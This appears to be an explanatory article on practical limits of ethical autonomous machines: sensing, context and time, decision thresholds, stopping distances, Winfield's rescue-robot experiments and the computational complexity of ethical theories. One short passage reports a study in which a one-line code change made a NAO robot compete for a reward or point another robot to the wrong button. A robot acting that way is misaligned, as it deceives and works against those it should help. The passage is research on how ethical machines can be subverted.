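# Practical constraints on ethical action by autonomous machines

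## Three limits on acting well: sensing, context and time

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can behave ethically and how to build them to do so. It draws on moral philosophy, robotics and computer science. Its main subject is autonomous systems, which are machines that sense, decide and act without a human directing each action. Examples include driverless cars, care robots, some weapons, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

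An autonomous system works in a repeating cycle. Sensors such as cameras and radar take measurements. Software turns these into a description of the situation (a person, eight metres ahead, walking left), chooses an action and sends a command to the motors or brakes. Each step can go wrong. The description may leave the person out, the action may not suit the situation, or the correct command may reach the brakes too late.

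Engineers have two broad ways of making such a machine behave well, usually called by names from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design. Moor's examples are equipment that warns a pilot when the ground is near and a cash machine that checks the account and caps daily withdrawals. Neither device has any concept of right and wrong; its designers identified dangerous situations in advance and built in a reaction. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, interprets them for each case, and can work out what to do when they conflict. (Moor's other two kinds are machines that merely have ethical effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to an appointment on time, and full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as human adults do.) In an earlier article, *Taking the Intentional Stance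 Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree.

How well an implicit agent acts depends on its designers' foresight, which is one reason to want explicit agents. But a machine that reasons about ethics needs more facts and more time than one that just stops. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz starts with a robot that has simple built-in rules and adds moral calculation step by step. Each addition places new demands on the robot, which has to know who could be harmed and how badly, and finish calculating while it can still act.

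### The limits, with an example of each

A machine has a sensing limit when it cannot detect a morally relevant fact, detects it wrongly or detects it only with uncertainty. A kitchen smoke alarm, for example, gives a false alarm when it sounds for burnt toast and a miss when it stays silent during a fire. Better sensors make both errors rarer but do not eliminate them, and engineers still find the remaining uncertainty hard to handle. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the usual techniques for proving that a system meets its requirements do not capture uncertainty in perception well.

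A context limit is a machine's inability to determine which rule, or which exception to a rule, fits the situation. Scheutz imagines a warehouse delivery robot that stops whenever a person comes close. A worker who was about to dash past runs into it and gets hurt. The robot's sensors worked and it followed its safety rule, but the rule did not suit a person who was already moving and expected the robot to keep going. In another of his examples, a cat jumps onto a parked vacuum cleaner, the cleaner starts up, and the frightened cat sprains an ankle leaping off. This case involves both sensing and context limits, because the cleaner did not detect the cat and would have had no rule about cats even if it had.

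In 2009, Moor thought the lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to ethical robots, since computers then worked best in well-defined domains. Language models have since given machines far more general knowledge, but a machine may still misapply that knowledge in a given situation.

A time limit is the point after which even a well-chosen action no longer does any good. A lift door that reopens after closing on a hand has detected the hand and chosen the right response, but too late to prevent a bruise. The delay between an event and the machine's response is its latency. Sensors, software and brakes all add to it, and so does ethical reasoning, since applying some ethical theories takes more computation than a machine can finish in time to be useful.

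### Why agreement about ethics would not be enough

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) distinguish philosophical challenges, which concern which values matter and how to settle conflicts between them, from the practical challenges of getting a machine to carry out ethical reasoning at all. They hold that the practical challenges would keep machine ethics hard even if philosophers resolved all the philosophical ones.

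Their evidence is a survey of systems that researchers had already built. Most compromised in some way on working in real time. The time available varied widely, from minutes for software that advises a committee to fractions of a second for a robot that must prevent an accident. The systems were weaker still at gathering evidence. In the published trials, those that reasoned over logical or numerical descriptions of a situation either produced those descriptions by very simple means or received them ready-made. One of them, GenEth, ranks a care robot's possible actions by features that include the robot's readiness and the amount of good an action would do. A robot can measure its readiness, which is mostly a matter of battery charge, but no sensor exists for the amount of good an action would do.

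A simple case supports Dennis and Fisher. Everyone agrees that a car should not run over a child, but that agreement does not help the car detect a child behind a parked van or stop in a shorter distance. The context limit fits their division less neatly, because deciding what counts as an exception can itself be a moral question. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists doubt about how abstract values apply to concrete situations among the uncertainties that a running system must handle. Even if philosophers wrote down every exception, the machine would still have to recognise, each time, whether one applied.

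### Acting on uncertain evidence: the decision threshold

A machine that cannot be sure whether a hazard is present needs a decision threshold: the probability of a hazard at which it will act. Decision theory supplies a formula. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_f the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_f on average, since the action is wasted only if there is no hazard. Holding back costs p × C_m. Acting is the cheaper choice once p exceeds

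C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a needless stop and a missed hazard are equally bad, the machine should stop when the probability of a hazard is above one half. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A machine using that threshold should stop even for some hazards that are almost certainly not there, and in cases right at the threshold it will stop needlessly about 1,000 times for each time it stops for a real hazard. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains the body's defences in the same way. Pain, cough and anxiety often occur needlessly because a needless response does little harm and a missing one can be fatal.

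Elkan (2001) gives the general form of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that the costs need not be money and may differ from case to case. For a car, a needless hard stop has a low cost on an empty road. With a lorry close behind, it might have a cost of 50 on the same scale, which raises the threshold to 50/1,050, or nearly 0.05. So the machine has to understand its context before it can set the threshold correctly. Somebody also has to decide that a collision is a thousand times worse than a needless stop, because measurement cannot settle that.

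The formula also assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. Elkan derived how a probability should change when a hazard becomes more or less common and everything else stays the same. Suppose a sensor reading means a 50 per cent chance of a hazard in a place where half of all objects are hazards. The same reading means a 1 per cent chance in a place where one object in a hundred is a hazard. A machine that keeps its old probabilities when it moves to a place where hazards are more or less common will therefore misjudge what it senses.

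In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) calculated the expected loss from errors of this kind. Suppose acting needlessly counts as a loss of 1 and missing a real hazard as a loss of 1,000, and a machine assigns a probability of 0.0005 to a type of case in which the hazard is real three times in a thousand. It holds back, with an average loss of 3, when acting would have meant a loss of about 1. Engineers can fix this by correcting the probabilities or, usually, by moving the threshold. A harder fault arises when the machine assigns the same probability to different cases, such as drifting litter and people in dark clothing. That probability may be right on average across the group, but no threshold will then separate the people from the litter, so the machine has to learn to distinguish them.

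When a machine is unsure, it can pass the case to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves, for medical decisions, that this minimizes expected loss when the probability that action is needed lies between two thresholds. If a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a missed case 1,000 and asking 0.1, the machine should ignore cases below a probability of 0.0001, act on its own above 0.9 and ask about everything in between. If asking carries the same loss as a false alarm, the machine should never ask. The proof assumes that the person never errs and that the loss from asking is fixed, but on a road that loss grows while the machine waits for an answer.

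### Acting in time: stopping distance

The cost of delay is easy to calculate for a vehicle. A car that travels at speed v and responds after a latency of t seconds covers a distance of vt before its brakes act. If the brakes then slow it at a steady rate a, it covers a further v²/2a before it stands still. The stopping distance is the sum:

vt + v²/2a.

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a hard-braking deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 225/14, or about 16 metres. Each second of latency adds 15 metres, nearly as much as the braking itself.

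Suppose a person steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. With a latency of half a second, the car stops with more than a metre to spare. With a latency of one second, it hits the person at about 9 metres per second, and with two seconds it hits them at full speed, before it starts braking. A machine can often improve its estimate by taking another look, but that takes time, so the sensing limit and the time limit conflict. A low decision threshold eases the conflict by letting the car brake on weak evidence, but it causes more needless stops. Driving more slowly also helps, because at 10 metres per second the car can still stop in time with a latency of about 1.8 seconds, compared with only 0.6 seconds at 15 metres per second.

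### What a limited agent ought to do

A car that brakes for a shadow may have done the right thing given its evidence, although braking was pointless given the facts. Philosophers disagree about whether the facts or the agent's evidence determine what it ought to do. A standard example is the miners case, which *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić, 2013) traces to Derek Parfit. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and the water is rising. Rescuers can block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten live; if they block the wrong one, all ten die; if they block neither, one dies. Blocking a shaft at random means five deaths on average, so on the evidence the rescuers should block neither, even though they know this is not the best action given the facts.

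Parfit answered that "wrong" has several senses. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets them out. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong were the things the available evidence supports true, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong were the agent's own beliefs true. An act can be wrong in the evidence-relative sense but not the belief-relative one, as when someone overlooks a warning label on a poisoned sweet. The same difference can arise in a machine when its sensors record something that its software then discards or misreads. That possibility is central to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

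In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham argues that a conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong to do is asking a single question, so the dispute can't be resolved by separating different senses of "wrong". He gives a qualified defence of the view that the facts determine the answer, whether or not the person knows them. In his example, Chen flips a light switch to help a friend find her wallet, with no way of knowing that someone has wired the switch to a bomb, and twenty people die. On the view Graham defends, Chen acted wrongly but is not to blame. The main objection is that morality should guide action, and nobody can follow a rule that depends on unknown facts. Graham replies that those who press this objection rarely explain what such guidance involves.

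The objection is stronger for people who program machines, because software can respond only to the data it has. The decision threshold is entirely an evidence-relative rule. The fact-relative standard is still useful afterwards, when investigators ask what would have saved the victim and which missing fact the machine should have been able to detect.

The time limit raises the question of whether anyone can have a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers have traditionally answered no, on the principle that "ought implies can". Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, argues that the principle holds for some uses of "ought" and fails for others. It holds when an agent is deciding what to do now, since deliberating about impossible actions is pointless, but it fails when people state an ideal. When people assign blame, inability excuses the agent unless the agent is to blame for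 it. For example, a student who has no paper to hand in three minutes before the deadline is excused if the reason is a month in a coma, but not if it is an evening at the cinema.

Ordinary usage seems to agree. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey about a man called Adams who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon and can no longer get there. When his car had broken down, 68 per cent of respondents denied that he still ought to be there at noon, but when he had stayed at home because he did not feel like going, 60 per cent said that he still ought to. Another study that Henne and colleagues cite found a different pattern, with 80 per cent saying that a man physically unable to collect a friend from the airport was still obliged to. Surveys show how people use a word and cannot prove a moral principle, but the lunch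 results fit Bradley's account of blame well.

The car that is 25 metres from a pedestrian and needs 31 metres to stop cannot stop in time, so at that moment it has no duty to. Its owners and designers may still be responsible. Bradley relies on the principle that anyone whose action foreseeably causes an inability, which in turn foreseeably causes a harm, is responsible for both, even if the inability is someone else's. This could apply to whoever chose the car's speed, accepted its latency and sent it onto a street where people step out from between parked cars.

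How far designers and companies are responsible for what a machine does depends on what they could foresee. Limits of context are the hardest to judge because, as Scheutz says, designers cannot imagine every use and setting of a robot, though they can foresee that some unimagined ones will turn up. Bradley notes that philosophers also disagree about whether people are responsible for effects they should have foreseen but did not. That dispute covers a company that never worked out its car's stopping distance, but not one that worked it out and kept the speed the same.

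## A laboratory robot that must rescue people from a hole

Designers cannot foresee every situation, so some roboticists have tried to build robots that predict the consequences of their own actions. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested whether a small wheeled robot with this ability would risk its own safety to keep a person from falling into a hole. A second robot played the person.

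### The consequence engine

Winfield and colleagues named the first robot A, after Isaac Asimov. It used a simulator containing a model of itself, the hole and anyone moving nearby, which they call a consequence engine. The engine started from everyone's current position and heading and predicted, for each of A's possible next actions in turn, where A and the person would end up. A scoring step rated the danger to both, and A's ordinary controller used the ratings to choose an action. The cycle then repeated with updated positions.

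Danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a slow collision at 4. Winfield and colleagues give an example in which the robot and a person are both heading for the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot avoids the hole, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |
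| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |

A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still. Under the rule in the experiment, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person, which here means causing a collision.

This priority is absolute, so a robot following the rule would let itself be destroyed to reduce a person's danger from 4 to 3. Winfield and colleagues note the resemblance to Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that the robot is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

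The physical robot used a sum instead of the table. Each possible destination scored points for being close to A's goal. If the simulator predicted danger to someone else, destinations close to that person scored more.

### Thirty actions every half second

The engine ran every 0.5 seconds, and the simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle could cover 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds of simulated events. Winfield and colleagues chose to look 10 seconds ahead, enough time for the "person" to travel 0.7 metres and A at most 1 metre. The engine could therefore simulate 300/10 = 30 possible actions per cycle. *Experiments in artificial culture*, a later paper on storytelling robots, describes the same figures as typical.

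In general,

number of actions = cycle time × simulator speed / look-ahead time,

so a designer who wants more of one thing has to give up some of another. The 30 actions were destinations on a six-by-five grid, which covered one square metre around the hole and the goal. The whole arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, about four times that area. A grid with the same spacing across all of it would have had about 120 points and needed a two-second cycle.

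Allowing for uncertainty would also require more simulations per action. The engine simulated each action once and got one predicted outcome, but a decision threshold requires a probability. If the engine estimated that probability by simulating each action ten times from slightly different starting positions, the same total number of simulations would cover only three actions instead of 30.

### Three trials

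In the first trial A was alone, and the direct route to its goal ran through the hole. It went round the hole every time.

The second trial added robot H, the stand-in for a person, which drove straight towards the hole and could not detect it. In every run, A left its route and drove into H's path, which set off H's collision avoidance and turned H away from the hole. A then continued to its goal.

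The third trial added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In a blog post about the experiment, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs. A rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, for a total of 22 of 66 possible rescues.

Winfield writes that there was clearly time to rescue one robot. He saw in the videos that A sometimes "dithers". It starts towards one robot, turns almost at once towards the other, and is then too late for both. The paper shows one failed run step by step. A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds and had missed its chance by 10.5 seconds. The engine ran nine or ten times in those five seconds or so.

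A went back and forth because the engine kept no record of its previous choice. H and H2 were in almost equal danger, so a small movement could change which of them was in more danger. Each half second of driving in the wrong direction delayed A by about a second, since it had to drive back, and in a second each stand-in got 7 centimetres closer to the hole.

The successes were largely luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted danger for one stand-in before the other. This gave A a head start towards that one, and in three runs it had time to reach the second as well.

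A failed in 14 runs because it had no rule for choosing between two equal claims to rescue, and so used up the time it had. This is a context limit. The sensors worked and the simulator ran fast enough in all 14 runs.

### What the experimenters supplied

A did very little sensing itself. An external camera system tracked each robot's position and heading using reflective markers on top of it, and A used its own infrared sensors only to avoid collisions at short range. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and the experimenters told A where it was. The simulator and the consequence engine ran on a laptop linked to A by wifi, because the simulator needed more computing power than A had. Winfield and colleagues had also programmed the model of the world in advance, so A could not have responded to a change in its surroundings.

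A real hole would be a much harder problem. *Multi-layer robotic controller for enhancing the safety of mobile robot navigation* tests a safety system for a smart wheelchair in simulation and treats holes in the floor as hazards that the wheelchair's onboard sensors cannot detect.

The engine also used a simple model of people, which assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed. H did so only roughly, but the engine made a new prediction every half second, which kept the errors small. People move less regularly than H, and some approach a hole on purpose. A would not distinguish a repair worker on the way to fix the hole from someone about to fall in, and would get in the worker's way.

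Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation is a poor way to establish risks to people's free will, and that a robot may have to find out what someone wants before it intervenes. They suggest that a home robot might check that a smoker knows the dangers and then not interfere. A robot that sees someone about to fall into a hole may not have time to ask.

### Ways to stop the dithering

Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a good reason not to let engineers decide whom to save, but a weaker reason for having no rule at all, since hardly anyone would defend losing both people when the robot could have saved one.

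The simplest remedy is a commitment rule, under which A keeps going towards whichever robot it chose first until that robot is safe or out of reach. If there was always time to rescue one robot, this rule would have turned the 14 failures into single rescues and raised the total rescued from 22 to at least 36 of 66. The rule needs almost no computing, because A only has to store the name of its current target while the engine keeps updating its predictions as before.

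The drawback of commitment is that the first choice may turn out to be wrong. H might stop on its own, or a third person might appear right at the edge. The rule therefore needs an exception for a much greater danger elsewhere, and somebody has to decide how much greater. If the margin is too small, the robot starts dithering again, and if it is too large, the robot fails to respond to an emergency.

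A random tie-break would be fair to two people with equal claims, and nobody would have to judge whose life matters more. A reader who commented on Winfield's post quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot faced with two equal harms chooses between them at random and then keeps to its choice. It has to keep to its choice because a robot that chose again at random every half second would still go back and forth. Exact ties are rare when measurements are noisy, so a robot would have to treat nearly equal scores as equal, and it would then sometimes choose at random when one person was in more danger.

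A faster cycle would probably help least. If the engine ran every 0.1 seconds on the same simulator, it could simulate 60 seconds per cycle. That is enough for six actions at the old look-ahead, or for 30 actions if A looked only two seconds ahead, in which time H moves 14 centimetres. A simulator five times as fast could test 30 actions at the old look-ahead, but A would still be comparing two nearly equal claims more often.

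A faster cycle might even have made the results worse. Winfield and colleagues attribute the lucky rescues partly to the slow cycle, which let A drive towards the first robot in danger for half a second before the engine ran again. That gave A a head start of up to 5 centimetres, compared with only 1 centimetre in a tenth of a second.

### Later robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the method to humanoid NAO robots about 60 centimetres tall. They saved computing time by having the rescuer consider at most five actions, which were going to either of two marked places or to one of three points on the expected path of the robot playing the human. They also assumed straight-line motion instead of running the full simulator. Each cycle took longer, at about one second, but the robots also moved more slowly. The "human" walked at about 3 centimetres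 per second and the rescuer at up to 8. The rescuer inferred where the human was going from the direction of its head, though overhead cameras still took the measurements. In four experiments, the rescuer put the human's safety above orders, and orders above its own safety.

Then Vanderelst and Winfield added a second human and a second danger, and the robot went to save the slower one, who was further from harm. They had not foreseen this, and they thought it more reasonable to save the person closest to danger first and then try for the other. The cause lies in how the robot scored safety. A person whose predicted final position is d metres from the danger gets the score

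1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

and the robot picks the single action with the highest total. Suppose it can stop a slow walker 1 metre from danger, for a score of 1.00, or a fast walker at 0.3 metres, for 0.62. Whoever it does not stop reaches the danger and scores 0.08. Saving the slow walker gives a total of 1.08 and saving the fast one only 0.70. Since the robot evaluates one action at a time, it cannot take into account that the slow walker could have waited. Planning a sequence of rescues would solve this, but the number of sequences multiplies with every step.

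The published version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), describes two changes related to timing. The robot discards any interception point that it cannot reach before the human does. It also overrides its current behaviour only if the best action scores at least 0.2 more than the next best, which prevents needless switching. This margin is the nearest thing to a commitment rule in these experiments, but if two people had equal claims to rescue, neither action would lead by 0.2, and the robot would carry on with what it was doing, even if that was its own errand.

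The same design can also do harm, because good prediction serves whatever goal the programmer sets. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had a NAO help another robot choose the right one of two buttons. They then changed one line of code, which made the NAO compete for the reward or point to the wrong button instead.

Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a corridor in which a robot with a consequence engine has to get past five others that move at random. The engine protects only the robot that uses it, so the robot never has to choose whom to save.

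Bremner, Dennis and colleagues returned to the rescue problem with NAO robots in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. Their robot generates three interception points only when its ordinary options would leave the human in danger, which saves computing time. It also ignores differences between options that are all safe enough, so small changes in sensor readings matter less.

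In one experiment, the robot preferred interception points where it would arrive early and wait. Earlier, it had arrived late and approached the human from the side. Now it met the human directly on the path, but the human got closer to the danger before stopping. The cycle still took about a second, external cameras still did the tracking, and the robot had only one human to save.

### Proving that the robot follows its rule

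Trials cover only the situations the experimenters set up, whereas model checking uses a program to explore every state a system can reach and test whether a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They rewrote the engine for their model checker and replaced the weighted sum used on the physical robot with a strict order of priorities.

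Researchers first modelled the robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that a human in danger never fell in if the robot had a safe path to them. They could not prove that both humans always stayed safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's opening move took it to the far corner before it could detect that anyone was in danger, and the hole then blocked its way back. However, the robot could cross the grid in one step, so this model could not reproduce the delay that had caused the failures in the laboratory.

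Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine alone, with four possible actions and every combination of four bad outcomes. They proved that it chose an action that would let a human fall only if every other action would do the same. The proof takes the predictions as given, so it would hold even if the simulator had put the hole in the wrong place. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that the engine considers one action at a time, cannot detect that an action leads to a position with only bad options left, and judges an outcome equally bad in every context.

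Bremner and colleagues brought the proof closer to a working robot by extracting the model automatically from the robot's decision code. They say one can show that a machine in an unpredictable world acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing. With two options to compare, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three, they gave up after a week. They succeeded only by adding assumptions, for example that if option 1 is better than 2 and 2 is better than 3, then 1 is better than 3. Even then, each proof took 64 to 76 hours and covered 1.7 million states.

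This work takes place before the robot goes into use, so it does not slow the robot's reactions, but it limits how many choices anyone can check. The robot in Bremner and colleagues' rescue tests compared five options, but they consider three enough for the proof because the planner adds three at a time. They also point to a method for monitoring a robot in operation to detect when the world no longer fits the proof's assumptions.

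## How much computation an ethical theory demands

The rescue robot had time to simulate 30 actions in each cycle before carrying out one of them. A machine that has to choose a combination of actions faces far more possibilities. Computational complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) applies it to the problems a machine would have to solve to follow the main ethical theories.

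### Tractable, NP-hard and undecidable problems

Suppose a relief agency's software has a list of n possible aid actions and must choose the set that does the most good. It has to judge whole combinations because the actions affect one another. A water pump is useless without fuel, and a second food convoy to the same village adds little. Each action can be included or left out, so there are 2^n combinations, which is more than a billion when n = 30. If the actions did not affect one another, the software could judge each one separately in n steps.

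Comparing every combination of 30 possible actions would take 34 years at one combination per second. A computer that compared a billion per second would need about one second for 30 actions, 13 days for 50 and about 37 years for 60. Each extra action doubles the number of combinations, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more action in the same time.

A problem is tractable if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. If the agency can afford at most two of its 30 actions, the software has only 465 sets to compare. That number grows roughly as n², so this version is tractable.

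The version without the cap is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Stenseke assumes, as most computer scientists do, that no such method exists. Choosing aid actions is NP-hard even if only pairs of actions interact. In that case, with 30 actions, a table of the actions and their 435 pairs holds all the facts the software needs.

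PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. They are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For an undecidable problem, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

### Consequentialism: plans and causes

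Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Stenseke first imagines a machine with an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any outcome. Choosing one of n possible actions then takes n questions, but choosing a combination of them takes about 2^n. Order often matters too, since warning a village before opening a dam is very different from warning it afterwards. Four actions make 15 combinations but 64 ordered plans, and ten actions make 1,023 combinations but nearly ten million ordered plans.

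Real machines have no oracle and must predict outcomes themselves. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a probability for each influence. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no facts about a runaway trolley, including whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. Eight facts have 256 possible combinations, which is manageable, but 30 have over a billion.

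The amount of computation depends heavily on the network's structure. If each of 30 facts depends only on the one before it, a machine can work along the chain in roughly 120 steps. If the network can have any structure, exact calculation is NP-hard, and so is approximation to a guaranteed accuracy. A designer can keep the network simple so that the machine calculates quickly, but this may leave out an important influence, such as the effect of rain on braking.

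### How a sensing limit adds to the calculation

Planning over many steps is easier for a machine that always knows what situation it is in. Engineers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each result. The best action depends only on the current state and the time left. If there are 100 states, two actions and five steps, a computer can find the best plan with about 100 × 2 × 100 × 5 = 100,000 multiplications.

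A machine with limited sensing cannot observe its state directly. It gets observations, such as a blurred shape that may be a person, and the right response depends on all of them so far, because a second blurred shape in the same place is stronger evidence than the first. With two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and over a billion after 30. Even a plan for five decisions has to specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories. With two actions available at each decision, there are 2^31, or about two billion, possible plans.

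Some methods find the best plan without comparing every possible plan, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite. When the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable.

When sensing is poor, the machine also has to decide whether to look again. The value of another look depends on what the machine would do after each thing it might see, so it has to plan for every possibility. Poor sensing therefore adds both the time for the extra look and the time to work out whether to take it.

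Designers can often make an endless task manageable by discounting later rewards. At a discount of 10 per cent per step, a harm ten steps away counts for 35 per cent as much as the same harm now. The machine can then ignore the distant future, and its designers can calculate the largest error this could cause, but someone has to defend giving later victims less weight.

Some problems remain hard even with discounting. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. Deciding which children to watch is PSPACE-hard in general, even if an approximate answer is enough.

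### Deontology: rules and other people

Deontology judges actions by rules or duties, and many researchers have assumed that it needs less computation than utilitarianism, but the evidence conflicts. Stenseke cites an analysis by Lindner and colleagues in which checking a finished plan against deontological rules takes time proportional to the plan's size, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. Reynolds had earlier found that both theories need exponential time in the worst case. Stenseke thinks any such comparison depends on what one takes each theory to require.

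Applying rules is very fast if the machine has a table of the right action for every situation, because it only has to look the action up. But 30 yes-or-no facts define over a billion situations, and somebody has to fill in the table correctly. The machine also has to recognise which entry applies, and the table does not remove the context limit.

The Golden Rule is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. A machine with 30 possible actions and ten preferences of its own needs 300 checks to apply the rule literally. But the literal rule has absurd results, since a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the machine instead considers ten preferences for each of 100 people, it needs 30,000 checks. That is still easy for a computer, but the machine also needs to know what those people want, and faster computing would not provide that information.

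Programmers who write moral rules in a formal logic face a trade-off between what the logic can express and how fast a machine can reason with it. Logics that cover time, knowledge and the effects of actions are mostly intractable, and part of one logic used for obligations is undecidable. Stenseke mentions a tractable logic that handles obligations, permissions and exceptions, but only for simple statements.

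Predicting other people's choices requires more computation. A driver at a junction tries to predict a second driver, who is trying to predict the first. A machine that considers four models of the other agent at each of four levels of "what she thinks I think" has to solve 4⁴ = 256 planning problems under partial observation. People seem to stop much sooner. Stenseke cites a study that fitted a model to data from many games and found an average depth of about 1.5 levels.

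Institutions can save much of this computation. A traffic light gives drivers signals that each has an interest in obeying. A computer can find arrangements of this kind in polynomial time, but finding the one that is best for everyone together is generally NP-hard. People also rely on courts to interpret unclear laws, which is one reason following rules looks easier than it is.

### Virtue ethics: learning from examples

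Virtue ethics centres on character, which people develop through practice. Stenseke does not try to analyse character as a whole and looks only at the ability to learn. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough for a learner:

(1/ε) × ln(H/δ).

Here H is the number of candidate rules the learner considers, ε is the highest error rate allowed after learning, and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding that rate. The formula assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right.

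Suppose a machine learns to recognise courageous acts from 20 yes-or-no features. If courage is a checklist, in which each feature must be present, must be absent or does not matter, there are 3^20 candidate rules. About 500 examples are then enough for an error rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If courage could be any pattern in those features, the same calculation gives 14.5 million examples, but the features can distinguish only about a million acts, so it would be quicker to ask a person about each one.

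Learning therefore saves work only if the designers have assumed roughly the right form for the virtue, and Stenseke thinks the real difficulty is justifying such assumptions morally. He also reports that finding a good rule can be NP-hard when some examples are mislabeled. Learning is the weakest part of his case against moral machines, because he acknowledges that learning systems do much better in practice than these results suggest, for reasons that theorists do not fully understand.

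### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke concludes that no machine can be morally perfect, in the sense of finding the exact best answer in every case in a reasonable time. No one expects this of a person. He advises engineers to aim instead for the best that limited resources allow.

These results describe the worst case, and hard cases may be rare. Stenseke argues that his simplified problems are no harder than real ones, because real ones contain at least as much information. But extra information often reveals patterns that make a problem easier. For example, if 30 aid actions are split evenly among six districts and interact only within a district, the software can plan each district separately, comparing 6 × 32 = 192 combinations instead of about a billion. Even if hard cases are rare, they may be the most serious ones, such as a flood that hits all six districts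 at once. An opponent can also create hard cases deliberately.

A second objection is that humans face the same limits. Stenseke largely agrees, and proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action should not require calculations its followers cannot complete. This applies "ought implies can" to thinking as well as acting. The principle excuses a machine that does its best, but not designers who give an urgent job to a slow planner.

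Good-enough answers may also suffice. The economist Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality for decisions made with limited information, time and computing power. One way to decide within these limits is to accept the first option that meets a set standard. If the aid software can stop at any plan that helps 1,000 people, it may finish almost at once, but if the standard is close to the best possible result, the search can be as hard as finding the best plan. Stenseke concentrates on exact answers because accepting anything less means justifying how far from the best is acceptable. That is a moral question, but people answer similar questions when they define reasonable care.

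Some fast approximation methods guarantee an answer within a known distance of the best one. But Stenseke points out that this distance can be very large, and that many real problems have no structure that a fast approximation could use.

### Two arguments from the halting problem

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a case in which a machine has all the facts but cannot always find the right answer. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and must release her otherwise. The robot can read the whole program, and nothing depends on chance.

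Suppose that when the software receives a signal n characters long, it runs the first n steps of a second program and diverts the train if that program has stopped by then. The software responds to every signal promptly, but it is dangerous only if the second program eventually stops. A robot that could always judge such software could therefore solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Given any supposed halting-checker, one could build a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The robot will therefore misjudge some programs or never finish judging them, and if it never finishes, an innocent engineer may stay in custody forever.

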